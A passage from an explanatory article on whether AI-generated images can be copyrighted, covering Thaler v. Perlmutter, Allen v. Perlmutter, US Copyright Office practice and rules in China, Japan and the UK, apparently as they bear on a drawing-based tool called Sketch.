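Courts have since confirmed that a machine can't be an author. *Thaler v. Perlmutter* concerned a picture that Stephen Thaler had applied to register, naming his AI system as its creator. The trial judge called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright", according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. An appeals court agreed in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The case has little direct bearing on Sketch, because Thaler didn't claim to have drawn anything.

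Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) points to *Allen v. Perlmutter* as a case that could clarify how much a human user can claim. Jason Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with a picture he generated in Midjourney and then edited. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's brief, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 2026), Allen entered prompts at least 624 times and got four pictures each time, giving him about 2,500 to choose from. The Office was willing to register his own changes, but he refused to give up his claim to the part Midjourney had generated.

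Allen's case was still undecided in early July, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared. Allen worked from text, so a defeat wouldn't undo the protection for drawings in *Rose Enigma*. If he won, people who only type prompts might be able to claim whole pictures, and drawing first would matter less legally.

The Office says in the same brief that it has registered thousands of works created using AI. Copyright begins when someone creates a work, so protection doesn't require registration. But anyone who wants to register a Sketch picture should keep a copy of the original drawing, since the provenance marks in the finished file may not show that the picture began as a drawing.

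Other countries apply different standards. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court protected a picture made with Stable Diffusion because the user had selected more than 150 prompts and then made adjustments. Japanese guidelines take into account the instructions, the number of attempts, the user's selection and any later corrections. British law has long protected computer-generated works without a human author, and it treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. When the US report came out, no court had settled how that rule applies to image generators.
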